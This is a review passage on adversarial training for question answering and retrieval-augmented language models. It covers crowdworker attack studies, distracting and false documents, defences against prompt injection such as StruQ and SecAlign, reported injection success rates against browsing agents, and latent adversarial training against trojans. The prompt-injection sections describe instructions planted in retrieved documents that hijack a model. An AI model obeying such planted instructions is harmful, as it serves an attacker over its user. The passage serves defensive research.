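Comparing these questions with SQuAD cannot isolate the effect of writing against a model, because the SQuAD writers worked years earlier under somewhat different conditions. In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*, Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) therefore randomly assigned crowdworkers to write questions against BERT-large, against ELECTRA-large, or with no model. In all, 741 people wrote questions about the same 10,000 Wikipedia passages. All three groups received the same base pay, but those writing against a model earned a bonus for each question that fooled it.

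Kaushik and colleagues also separated the effect of trying to fool a model from the effect of succeeding. If two of the five questions about a passage fooled BERT, for example, they put those two in one training set, two random questions from the same group in a second, and two random questions from the ordinary writers in a third. They did this for every passage where BERT had failed at least once, which gave three equal sets of about 11,300 questions covering the same passages.

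They added each set to 23,100 existing questions and trained RoBERTa on each combined set. The table shows its average F1 scores on the three *Beat the AI* sets and on twelve other question sets, which cover material such as news, films, biomedical texts and school textbooks.

| Training data | Three *Beat the AI* sets | Twelve other sets |
|---|---|---|
| Existing questions only | 37.5 | 59.1 |
| With ordinary questions | 42.2 | 61.4 |
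| With random questions from the adversarial writers | 49.7 | 60.3 |
| With questions that fooled BERT | 50.0 | 55.8 |

Training on questions written to beat a model clearly helped more against other adversarial questions than training on ordinary ones. But on the twelve other datasets, ordinary questions helped more than adversarial ones, and questions that had fooled BERT did more harm than good. The main exception was DROP, whose writers also had to beat a model. There, RoBERTa scored 58.0 with a random sample of the adversarial questions and 53.8 with the ordinary ones. Leaving DROP out would widen the advantage of ordinary questions.

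The benefit also depended on which model the writers were trying to fool. Training RoBERTa on adversarial questions raised its average on the *Beat the AI* sets by over 7 points more than training on ordinary questions when that model was BERT, but by only 2 to 3 points more when it was ELECTRA. ELECTRA itself did no better when trained on questions written to fool it than when trained on ordinary ones.

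Selecting for the model's errors also selects for bad questions, which could explain why the questions that fooled the model made worse training data than a random selection. One question that fooled BERT was "What is Lothal and its ancient location?", which has no single clear answer. Reviewers checked only about a fifth of the questions in the study, so many like this may have remained. Welbl and colleagues' random name swaps had also mostly worked better than swaps chosen because they defeated the model.

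The successful questions were also less representative. In test sets of 1,130 questions each, 148 of the ordinary writers' questions began with "when", compared with only 50 of the questions that fooled BERT. BERT was probably good at finding dates, so writers who wanted the bonus had reason to ask about something else. People who are paid for successful attacks will repeat whatever works quickly, even if they are free to try anything, so their questions cover some of the model's weaknesses thoroughly and neglect others.

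### Machine-written questions and new attackers

The 2021 study led by Bartolo used the human-written questions from *Beat the AI* to train a program that writes more of them:

1. A classifier marks phrases in SQuAD passages that could serve as answers.
2. A language model called BART writes a question for each phrase. It has trained on the *Beat the AI* questions and 10,000 from SQuAD.
3. Six reading-comprehension models answer the question. If at least five give the intended answer, the program keeps it. If not, but at least two of the models agree with each other, it uses their answer instead. Otherwise it discards the question.
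4. RoBERTa-large trains on the 314,811 questions that remain, and then on the human-written ones.

Step 3 does almost the opposite of keeping only questions that fool a model. It removes many flawed questions, but if the intended answer is right and most of the six models make the same mistake, the model being trained learns that mistake.

The researchers then recruited new writers and randomly assigned each to one of four versions of RoBERTa without revealing which. Writers earned $0.20 per question and a $0.50 bonus for each one that fooled the model, if an expert approved it. The researchers calculated the percentage of each writer's questions that succeeded, then averaged these percentages so that a few prolific writers could not dominate the result.

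| Training data | F1 on old questions written against RoBERTa | Success rate of new writers |
|---|---|---|
| SQuAD only | 26.4 | 20.7% |
| With human-written adversarial questions | 53.1 | 17.6% |
| With 314,811 machine-written questions as well | 58.0 | 8.8% |
| With a further 1.5 million machine-written questions | 57.8 | 12.3% |

Training on human-written adversarial questions doubled RoBERTa's score on old questions of the same kind but barely protected it against new writers. The share of new writers' questions that fooled the model fell only from 20.7% to 17.6%, and this drop may be due to chance, since each version faced only 30 to 40 writers and the study gives no error margins. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the old test set contains only questions that a model had already answered wrongly. Even so, anyone who looked only at the scores on old questions would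 have greatly overestimated the protection.

The machine-written questions, by contrast, added only 5 points to the score on old questions but halved the success rate of new writers. This is the strongest result so far against people who were free to invent their own questions. About one question in eleven still succeeded, though some of these were debatable. One asked which Harvard scholar works in a field closely related to physicist Lisa Randall's. The expected answer was an astrophysicist, but the model named another physicist.

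It is unclear what caused the improvement. No version of RoBERTa in the human test had trained on machine-written questions in an ordinary style, so the gain may have come less from the adversarial style than from the extra data or the answers from six models. RoBERTa also became better at ordinary reading, and its F1 on SQuAD rose from 90.2 to 94.3. The same kind of model had reached 93.6 in *Beat the AI* after training on SQuAD alone, so the machine-written questions may partly have made up for a poorly trained baseline.

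The researchers also measured how often each model failed CheckList, a collection of small tests of particular skills. Several of these belong to other attack families:

| Test | SQuAD only | With human-written questions | With 314,811 machine-written questions as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two neighbouring letters swapped in the question | 12.5% | 12.8% | 7.0% |
| Random sentence added to the passage | 14.9% | 14.5% | 6.3% |
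| A person's name changed throughout | 9.1% | 10.2% | 4.8% |
| "Not" in the question only | 85.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The model learned from human-written questions to handle ones such as "Who is not an advisor?", which writers could easily ask. But this training gave no protection against misspellings, added sentences or changed names. Writers could search freely for attacks only within the limits of the task, and the training transferred to other families of attack as poorly as in most of Si and colleagues' experiments on exam questions.

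The machine-written questions reduced these other failures by roughly half. The gap between RoBERTa's ordinary SQuAD score and a perfect score also shrank by about 40%, so much of the reduction may come from a general improvement in reading comprehension. The result is still useful for robustness to unseen attacks, however much the adversarial style of the questions contributed to it.

### Twenty rounds instead of one

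All three studies collected questions against models that never changed. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) instead retrained the model after each round and had people attack the new version. Their task was natural language inference, here judging whether a statement follows from a paragraph, rather than question answering.

To make 20 rounds affordable, the study used only ten paragraphs, all from books in Project Gutenberg. In each round, one group of crowdworkers wrote statements with no model to fool, a second tried to fool a fixed RoBERTa model, and a third tried to fool a RoBERTa model trained on all of the third group's earlier examples. Each group wrote 550 statements per round, and about 7,000 examples per group remained after other crowdworkers checked the labels. The main test was about 1,000 statements that researchers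 wrote about the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model.

Ordinary examples gave the best results over the first four rounds, but then their benefit levelled off. After 20 rounds, the model trained on examples written against the updated opponent reached 84.4% accuracy. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary examples, which implies about 79% accuracy for that model. The model trained on examples written against the fixed opponent scored between the two. People reached 93.2%. Over the rounds, writers fooled the updated opponent less and less often, while their success against the fixed one stayed roughly constant.

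The advantage was partly specific to RoBERTa. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on the same data, it scored 83.1% with ordinary examples, 84.6% with the fixed opponent and 85.8% with the updated one.

They then tested RoBERTa on two existing inference datasets with different texts. One of these, HANS, tests for a shortcut based on shared words. All three kinds of training left the model's performance on these datasets about the same, although twenty rounds of attacks had made it better at judging new statements about ten familiar paragraphs.

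### Why the results differ

On non-adversarial tests, adversarial writing produced better results in Wallace and colleagues' study and usually worse results in Kaushik and colleagues' study. Most of this disagreement disappears when tests on texts from outside the collection are considered separately. On those tests, Kaushik and colleagues found losses on most sets and Wallace and colleagues found no difference, so neither study found a general advantage for adversarial writing.

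The amount of data per text may explain much of the remaining difference between the studies. In the inference study, each paragraph received nearly 40 usable examples in every round, and ordinary examples still did better for the first four rounds. The randomised study had only about three questions per passage in each training set, so its ordinary writers may never have run out of new things to ask. Updating the opponent cannot explain the whole difference, because examples written against the fixed opponent also overtook ordinary ones by the end.

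*Beat the AI* appears to give a more favourable result on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries answered from Wikipedia. RoBERTa scored 66.9 on this set after training on questions written against BiDAF, and 62.8 after training on the same number of SQuAD questions. In the randomised study, where the ordinary questions came from comparable writers, the difference was less than a point (62.6 compared with 61.7). The larger gain may come from other differences between the BiDAF and SQuAD questions, or from writing questions against a weaker model.

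More recent papers use adversarial questions for other purposes. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) describes asking a language model for a question that resembles an existing one but has a different answer, spread across at least three other documents. Those documents then serve as irrelevant material in a test. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) uses adversarially designed quiz questions to study when people should rely on an AI system's answer. Neither use tests whether training on such questions protects a model against attacks from another source.

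Human-written attacks cost more than automatic ones. Bartolo and colleagues spent about $27,000 on 36,000 questions, or 75 cents each, including training the writers and checking their work. Kaushik and colleagues spent about $50,000 over seven months on more than 150,000 questions, a third of which were ordinary questions rather than attacks. However, each of their final training sets contained fewer than 15,000 questions.

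Wallace and colleagues estimate that an adversarial example costs about twice as much as an ordinary one, and argue that the extra cost is still worthwhile in a long collection effort. For a shorter effort, the randomised study probably overstates the benefit of adversarial writing, because it compared equal numbers of questions, and a developer with a fixed budget could buy roughly twice as many ordinary ones. Buying more adversarial questions of the same kind also brings diminishing returns. In the 2021 study led by Bartolo, RoBERTa's scores began to level off after 5,000 to 6,000 of them, and going from 8,000 to 10,000 added only half a point.

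## Language models that answer from retrieved documents

People now often encounter reading comprehension in retrieval-augmented generation, where a search component picks passages from the web or a company's files and a language model uses them to answer a question. The crowdworkers who attacked earlier models could change only the question. With retrieval, the passages can be misleading too, and anyone who can publish a web page may be able to add text to the model's input.

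Some retrieved passages cover the right topic but lack the answer, much like AddSent's sentences. Others contain a false answer. A passage may also contain an instruction, such as a line in a product review telling the model to recommend the product.

### Irrelevant documents

Luo, Abudukelimu and colleagues (2026), in *MUDDLE*, measured how much irrelevant documents hurt three recent models. They used 270 questions about 85 long documents. Each model read the right document alone, or with two or four others of 10 to 40 pages each. These were either on a similar topic or drawn at random from documents of similar length. Luo and colleagues used a model, automatic checks and human review to screen out similar documents that contained the answer. Another language model judged the answers, with these accuracies in per cent:

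| Documents supplied | gpt-5-mini | gemini-3.5-flash | grok-4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right document alone | 76.3 | 73.3 | 74.4 |
| With two random documents | 76.7 | 72.2 | 72.6 |
| With two similar documents | 73.7 | 71.1 | 73.3 |
| With four random documents | 74.8 | 71.1 | 70.7 |
| With four similar documents | 70.7 | 72.6 | 68.2 |

Four similar documents lowered accuracy by 0.7 to 6.2 points, whereas a single AddSent sentence halved the average F1 score of the 2017 models. This test is milder than AddSent because nobody wrote the documents to mislead a model. Even without distraction, all three models got about a quarter of the questions wrong.

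Passages chosen or written to mislead do more damage. *Seemingly Plausible Distractors in Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2024) reports that GPT-4 lost 14 F1 points when the researchers added four misleading paragraphs. Amiraz and colleagues gave seven open-weight models one passage with the answer and one distracting passage. Distracting passages that scored above 0.8 on their scale of distracting effect lowered accuracy by 6 to 11 points, while those below 0.2 lowered it by 0.5 to 5.4 points.

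*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) tested seven reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. On three sets of questions answered from documents, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79.0 without distractors, 77.0 with a random document, and 44.8 with a distractor that a language model had written for the question. The open-weight gpt-oss-120b started lower, at 74.1, but fell only to 58.1. A higher score without distractors therefore did not mean better resistance to them. The models reasoned for longer when distractors resembled the question more closely, but their accuracy still fell.

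Two features of this study probably exaggerate the damage. Lee and colleagues filtered out distractors that helped with the answer, but this filter doesn't ensure that a careful reader could still find it. They also averaged scores across eleven tests with the harmonic mean, which gives heavy weight to very low scores, and reported drops of up to 80%. For the model with the 80% drop, one tool-use score fell from 10.2 to 0.8 and pulled down the whole average. With an ordinary average, that model's drop is about 45%.

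### False documents

*DRNOISE* (2026) describes a test with a document that contains a wrong answer. It gives agents, here language models that run their own searches, 100 research tasks. One task asks which supplier held a current safety certification on a certain date and also delivered all three of its March shipments on time. No document names the supplier, but an agent can identify it by combining certification and delivery records, and a second set of records leads to the same answer. In the altered version, the researchers add a short trade review that names a different supplier. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

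| Model | Without the false document | With the false document |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3 | 26.0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7 | 1.0 |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0 | 1.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7 | 15.7 |

Unlike in *MisleadQA*, a careful reader could still find the right answer here, because the records refute the false claim. But the test measures persistence as much as comprehension, because finding the true answer takes several searches and finding the false one may take only one. Agents that gave the false answer tended to search less, but some gave it even after finding records that refuted it.

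A formula in *DRNOISE* shows how a capable agent can fail in this way. Suppose that refuting the false claim takes m steps and that, after seeing the claim, the agent stops checking with probability s before each step. If it repeats the false claim whenever it stops early, it gives the wrong answer with probability

1 − (1 − s)^m.

For s = 0.2 and m = 5, this is 67%, even if the agent would solve every task without the false document. Allowing more searches would not help, because the agent stops before it reaches the limit. Prompting the agents to verify claims reduced but did not eliminate the losses. The losses also depended on the surrounding software, since GPT-5.4 lost 66 points in the main comparison but 48 in a different research system.

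*The Facade of Truth* (2026) reports that models show a related weakness when judging whether claims are misinformation. In its hardest setting, fabricated evidence lowered their accuracy by 43.8% to 82.5% in relative terms. A person given only that evidence might also believe it, so these figures are weaker evidence of poor reading than the results with supplier records.

### Training on distracting passages

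In work first released in 2023, Yoran and colleagues fine-tuned language models on a mixture of relevant and irrelevant passages. In 2024, Fang and colleagues introduced RAAT, a form of adversarial training for retrieval. According to *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (2025), Fang's team distinguished relevant, irrelevant and counterfactual noise and found that smaller models were more easily distracted. Another benchmark lists seven kinds of noise. The 2025 paper notes that training against such a detailed list would take a lot of computation, which is a practical version of Liu and colleagues' objection to listing attacks.

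Testing on noise left out of training shows how much of the list a developer needs. Amiraz and colleagues fine-tuned two Llama models on 800 questions with five passages each. One training set used ordinary search results. Another used the most distracting passages they could retrieve or generate. The table averages accuracy over three question sets (Natural Questions, PopQA and TriviaQA), counting only questions for which at least one passage contained the answer:

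| Training passages | 3B model, ordinary search results | 3B model, hard passages | 8B model, ordinary search results | 8B model, hard passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.8 | 54.6 | 71.9 | 60.6 |
| Ordinary search results | 71.2 | 58.3 | 77.3 | 68.1 |
| Hard passages | 68.8 | 64.8 | 73.6 | 70.7 |

Protection gained by training on ordinary search results transferred to hard passages, but how well depended on the model. On hard passages, the 8-billion-parameter model improved about three-quarters as much as it did when trained on hard passages, and the 3-billion-parameter model little more than a third as much. Training on hard passages was not the best preparation for ordinary search results, although those ought to be easier.

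The largest gains in the study came when none of the five passages contained the answer. On TriviaQA, training on hard passages raised the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy on such questions from 39.8% to 68.9%. The model must have answered mostly from memory, so this gain does not reflect better reading.

*Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation* tests transfer between kinds of noise more directly. Its authors fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B with five retrieved documents per question, in some versions replacing the least relevant with random ones. They then tested three changes: replacing four of the five documents with random ones, skipping the step that reorders search results by relevance, and supplying 20 documents instead of five. They report how much of its ordinary score each model kept. Multiplying that share by the ordinary score gives these approximate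 scores on general-knowledge questions:

| Training | Ordinary documents | Four random documents | No reordering | Twenty documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 53 | 51 | 51 | 52 |
| Short reference answers | 65 | 54 | 60 | 62 |
| Short reference answers, random documents added | 61 | 57 | 58 | 60 |
| Answers written by another model | 64 | 56 | 60 | 61 |
| Answers written by another model, random documents added | 60 | 59 | 56 | 55 |

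Adding random documents to the training data raised the score against random documents by about 3 points but lowered every other score, by up to 6 points. The version with short reference answers kept a larger share of its ordinary score under all three kinds of noise, but this was partly because the ordinary score itself had fallen. A user who receives 20 documents would have got slightly more correct answers from the model trained without random documents.

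Lee and colleagues compared different ways of learning from the same distracting material. Plain fine-tuning trains a model to reproduce a given answer. They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own attempts and receives a reward for a correct final answer. A third method added a reward when the model copied or paraphrased the useful information into a marked part of its reasoning. Averaged over the three sets of questions answered from documents, the scores with written distractors were:

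| Training | Qwen3-4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 18.4 | 48.3 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 18.4 | 16.5 | 30.4 |
| Reward for the answer | 27.4 | 36.1 | 51.4 |
| Rewards for the answer and the useful information | 29.7 | 32.7 | 53.2 |

Plain fine-tuning lowered all three scores, which Lee and colleagues attribute to the models losing abilities they already had. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (2026) gives a more specific explanation, that ordinary fine-tuning disturbs the model's attention pattern, meaning how strongly it weighs each part of the input. The style of the training answers can also lower scores. In *Adapting Large Language Models for Multi-Domain Retrieval-Augmented-Generation*, fine-tuning on short reference answers cut Llama-3.2-1B's score on questions needing long answers from 52 to 42, while fine-tuning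 on another model's fuller answers raised it to 61. A drop after adversarial training may therefore have little to do with the adversarial examples.

Adding a reward for finding useful information improved two of the three models by about 2 points over rewarding the answer alone. But Lee and colleagues trained and tested on the same three kinds of distractor: random documents, unrelated conversations and written distractors. The tests used new examples from different sources, but did not include a new type of attack.

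### Larger models and adversarial training compared

A newer model may resist distraction because its developers trained it on distracting text or because it reads better in general. Comparing *MUDDLE*'s three models cannot separate these causes, since they differ in size, design and training data all at once. A clearer comparison varies model size and adversarial training separately, as Roy Choudhury and Rajasingh did with two ELECTRA models. Their exact match scores were:

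| Model | Training | SQuAD | AddSent |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELECTRA-small, 14 million parameters | Ordinary | 78.2 | 54.0 |
| ELECTRA-small | With AddSent | 62.9 | 66.6 |
| ELECTRA-base, 110 million parameters | Ordinary | 85.5 | 68.9 |
| ELECTRA-base | With AddSent | 90.0 | 88.4 |

Using the larger model without adversarial training raised the AddSent score by 14.9 points. Training the smaller model on AddSent raised it by 12.6. Doing both raised it by 34.4, more than the sum of the separate gains, so the larger model also learned more from the attack examples. After adversarial training, the smaller model scored 15 points lower on ordinary questions and did better under attack than without it, which suggests it had learned to recognise AddSent. Possible overlap between the training and test data could inflate the gains from training in both models.

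The larger Llama models tested by Amiraz and colleagues also lost less accuracy when a hard passage was added to the one with the answer. The drop was 11.1 points for the 3-billion-parameter model, 6.7 for the 8-billion one and 5.9 for the 70-billion one. They appear to have chosen each model's hard passages according to which ones lowered its accuracy, so the comparison probably understates the advantage of size. The models also come from slightly different Llama releases. In the fine-tuning experiment, though, the 3-billion-parameter model trained on hard passages scored 64.8 on such passages, above the 60.6 of the 8-billion-parameter model without fine-tuning.

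In Lee and colleagues' results, the untrained Qwen3-30B-A3B scored almost 19 points higher than the best-trained Qwen3-4B. Training can make up for a modest difference in size on distractors like those in the training data, but probably not for a large one. None of these comparisons varies model size and training while also testing an attack family left out of training, so it is hard to tell how much of current models' resistance to new attacks comes from adversarial training.

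### Instructions inside documents

A language model receives the user's request and the retrieved documents as one stream of text. If a document contains an instruction, the model may follow it as though it came from the user. Security researchers call such an instruction a prompt injection. It fits the definition of an adversarial example, because a careful reader asked to summarise a document would not obey an instruction in it.

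One defence teaches the model to treat instructions and data differently. StruQ, an early example, places the user's request and the documents in separate slots marked by reserved symbols, and filters those symbols out of the documents. It then fine-tunes the model to ignore instructions in the documents, using examples that pair documents containing instructions with answers to the user's request alone.

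*SecAlign* (2024) adds a direct comparison between right and wrong behaviour. Each training example has three parts:

- x, an input with the user's instruction and a document containing another instruction.
- y_w, a response that follows the user's instruction.
- y_l, a response that follows the instruction in the document.

SecAlign uses preference optimisation to train a model to follow the user's instruction over instructions in a document. For example, if the user asks for a summary of a hotel review that includes the line "write a poem about the sea", SecAlign trains the model to prefer the summary to the poem. Plain fine-tuning would only make the summary more probable, whereas with preference optimisation the model also learns from the response it should avoid. Large training sets are easy to build because the user's instruction always takes priority, so nobody has to judge which response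 is better. But users sometimes want a model to follow a document, such as a recipe or assembly instructions, and a model that learned the rule too broadly might refuse.

*SecAlign* bases its case on unseen attacks, criticising earlier defences as brittle against attacks absent from fine-tuning. It tests its own defence on five models against six attack types, three with fixed wording and three with text produced by automated optimisation. In the terms used for reading comprehension, the optimised attacks are new types within one family, since they all insert instructions into the data. The researchers later used an improved version to build a 70-billion-parameter open-weight model, which they describe as more robust than existing industry solutions, particularly when the model acts as an agent. Attacks adapted to a particular defence often lower its measured protection, so scores against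 a fixed set of attacks are best read as an upper limit.

### What developers report about deployed models

In 2026, developers published measurements of prompt injection in system cards, the technical reports that accompany new models. The results depend heavily on the model's working environment. VentureBeat reported in February that all 200 attempts to attack Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface and reasoned at length, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without additional safeguards. Within 200 attempts, attacks succeeded 78.6% of the time without the safeguards and 57.1% with them.

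If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, the success rate would reach 79% after eight attempts. It actually took 200, which suggests the model was easy to mislead in some situations and almost impossible in others. The average for a single attempt is therefore a poor guide to the worst situations, which a determined attacker would look for.

Later models did better, but the added safeguards account for much of the improvement. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* (2026), the share of attack attempts that succeeded in a web-browsing test fell from 50.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.5% for Claude Opus 4.8, both without safeguards. Claude Mythos Preview, which was not on general sale at the time, had a rate of 5.9%. Safeguards reduced the rate for Opus 4.8 to 0.5%, and with safeguards on and extended reasoning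 off, no attack succeeded in any of the 129 test environments.

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browsing scenarios for the next model, Claude Opus 5. This alone does not show that Opus 5 resists attacks better than Opus 4.8, which had already reached zero in one configuration. Even if the scenarios were a random sample of real ones, the result would be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%. A separate test by the security firm Gray Swan is better evidence of progress, because the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5% for Opus 4.8 to 2.0% for Opus 5.

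In an earlier Gray Swan test, described in The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the success rate of very strong attacks rose from 4.7% on the first attempt to 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within a hundred. The tests may differ in their attacks and conditions, so these figures can't be combined with those for Opus 5 to show a trend.

OpenAI's figures are harder to compare. VentureBeat notes that the GPT-5.5 system card covers only tests of known attacks delivered through connectors to outside services. For GPT-5.6, TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) describes a low failure rate for attacks made directly through the chat and higher rates for those that came through tools and external content, the route relevant to retrieved documents.

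All these figures come from tests, not from attacks on real users. They also do not separate the effect of training against injected instructions from the effect of a more capable model, because both can change between model generations. The comparison with and without safeguards isolates only the effect of the safeguards. Isolating the effect of the training would require comparing two copies of the same model, only one of which had been trained on injected instructions.

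### Training on altered activations

Defences against distracting passages and injected instructions both start with examples of what might go wrong. Latent adversarial training works instead on the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as the model reads. It looks for small changes to these numbers that would make the answer worse, then trains the model to answer correctly despite them. This makes it the closest current equivalent of Liu and colleagues' advice to strengthen a model where it is weak without listing attacks.

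Let g be the early part of the network, which turns an input x into activations, and h the later part, which turns activations into an answer. Adversarial training with noise in the input minimises the worst loss

max L(h(g(x + δ)), y),

where y is the right answer and δ is any change no larger than a chosen limit ε. Latent adversarial training moves the change to the middle of the network:

max L(h(g(x) + δ), y).

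Yang and colleagues similarly altered the model's input by adding noise to its word vectors during training. Altering a deeper layer affects more abstract features.

In a toy reading-comprehension model, suppose one activation, a, measures how well the names around the true answer match the question, and another, b, measures how many words a false sentence shares with the question. The model gives the true answer if the margin, 2a − b, is above zero. For one passage, a is 1.0 and b is 1.2, so the margin is 0.8 and the model answers correctly. Changing the activations by a length of 0.5 in the worst direction lowers a by 0.45 and raises b by 0.22, which brings the margin down to −0.32, so the model would give the false answer.

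Training on this failure might change the rule to 2a − 0.2b. The margin is then 1.76, and the worst change of the same size lowers it only to 0.76. The model has learned to give less weight to shared words, even though its training included no misleading sentences. AddSent, AddAny and a misleading web page could all raise b, so this one correction might protect against all three. It would not protect against an attack that mainly lowers a, for example by misspelling the names.

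*Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) tests the method on image recognition, language understanding and text generation. The method made models more robust to new classes of attack and to trojans, which are hidden faults that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger. It did so without any training examples that set off the failures, which is the kind of evidence needed to support Liu and colleagues' second claim. But the paper also reports cases in which training for robustness made a model more vulnerable to new failures, as had happened with some image classifiers.

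*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a targeted version of this training, which searches for activation changes that promote a particular harmful behaviour. Developers have to name the behaviour they want to prevent, but not the attacks that might cause it. For reading comprehension, the behaviour might be answering from a sentence about the wrong person. A list of such behaviours could be much shorter than a list of attacks, but it could still be incomplete.

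Developers using latent adversarial training must also choose which layer to alter and how large a change, ε, to allow, and these choices affect what the method protects against. If ε is too small, the changes may be weaker than those a real document produces, since several pages of misleading text can alter many activations at once. If ε is too large, the search may find combinations of activations that no text could produce, and training against them would reduce the model's accuracy to protect against impossible inputs. There seems to be no published test of the method on AddSent or on distracting retrieved passages, so its value for reading comprehension is unknown.
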